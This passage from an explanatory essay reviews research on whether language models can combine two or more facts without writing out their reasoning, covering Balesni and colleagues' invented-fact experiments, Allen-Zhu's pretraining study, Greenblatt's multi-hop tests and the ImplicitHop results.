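Sometimes the components are facts rather than operations. To answer a *two-hop* question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to know that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Models usually answer such questions correctly if they can write out the first step, but they often fail if they have to answer immediately, even when they can answer a separate question about each fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the model had identified the linking name (here, John Lennon) internally, but later stages of its computation often did not use it.

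These tests need the same precaution that Bryant and Trabasso took when they checked that children remembered the premises. They also need a guard against memorised answers, because a model's training data may include the fact that the performer of *Imagine* was married to Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. For 450 such sets of facts, they also trained the models on questions that combined the facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, with and without written reasoning. They then tested the models on another 243 sets, for which the training had included only the separate facts.

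The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out their working, but no better than chance when they could not. More practice with single facts could not have helped, and 450 demonstrations of how to combine them did not help either.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the failure came from the order in which the models store the facts. A language model processes text through a fixed series of layers, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if it retrieves the first in an earlier layer. The researchers forced the models to store the facts in the right order, but this did not help. They had already doubted that order was the whole problem, because about half of the pairs would be in the right order if facts were stored at random. Training the model to represent the linking name partway through its computation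 did not help either. The researchers suspect that a model learns "Hay" as an answer to one question and as the subject of another, and that the two representations do not match.

The 2025 revision of the paper describes conditions in which models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning, which a researcher who stopped at the earlier result might have thought impossible. Llama 3 8B scored above chance when both facts were in the prompt or had appeared in the same training document. In the second case, the model could simply have learned to associate Russ with Showing, much as Bryant and Trabasso's children could have learned the order of the sticks during training.

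The most convincing success involved one invented fact and one real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as the favourite programming languages of fictional people, and then asked who created a given person's favourite language. The answer cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. Combining the facts whenever it could recall both would have given about 64%, so it succeeded in roughly a third of those cases. Nobody has explained why using one real fact makes such a difference.

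Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked how much pretraining it takes for this ability to appear. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens of text. The test used about the simplest possible two-hop questions, with all the facts in the prompt. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time.

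No model reliably beat guessing. The best were the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design, which got about 50% right. Allowing for lucky guesses, they made the connection about a quarter of the time. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. His models that keep a compressed memory of the text instead of looking back at it had trouble finding even a single birth year among 500 unrelated tokens. Their failures on the harder test are therefore weak evidence of whether they could have combined two facts.

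Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, arguing that later training tends to sharpen skills a model already has. Qu's results support part of this advice, since reinforcement learning had no effect without a few hundred worked combinations. But the results also show that such examples can still work when added after pretraining, at least for a very simple task.

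Larger and more recent models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. These questions combine facts that seldom appear together, and always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, along with 34% of the three-hop questions. Greenblatt also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the individual facts, and it got 99.7% of them right. GPT-4, an older model, may have got fewer right, so missing knowledge could explain part of its low score.

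Greenblatt obtained the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which adds no information but gives the model more computation before it has to answer. This raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Having to answer at once was therefore a task demand that hid part of the models' ability. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning in the normal way, and estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its score.

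*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at multi-hop questions than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The examples shown exaggerate the difference because Sol does badly on all of them, but Astra does answer some of them well.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) helps show what the models still lack. Three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered questions about chains of facts with their written reasoning switched off. All three knew every fact in the chains. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops.

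Putting facts in the prompt compensates for a missing prerequisite, but here it worked very well for models that already knew the facts, so it cannot have helped by supplying the knowledge itself. More likely, it helped because a model that can state a fact when asked directly may still be unable to recall it partway through answering another question. Testing single facts will not reveal this difference, just as testing single operations did not reveal which of Qu's models could learn to combine them.
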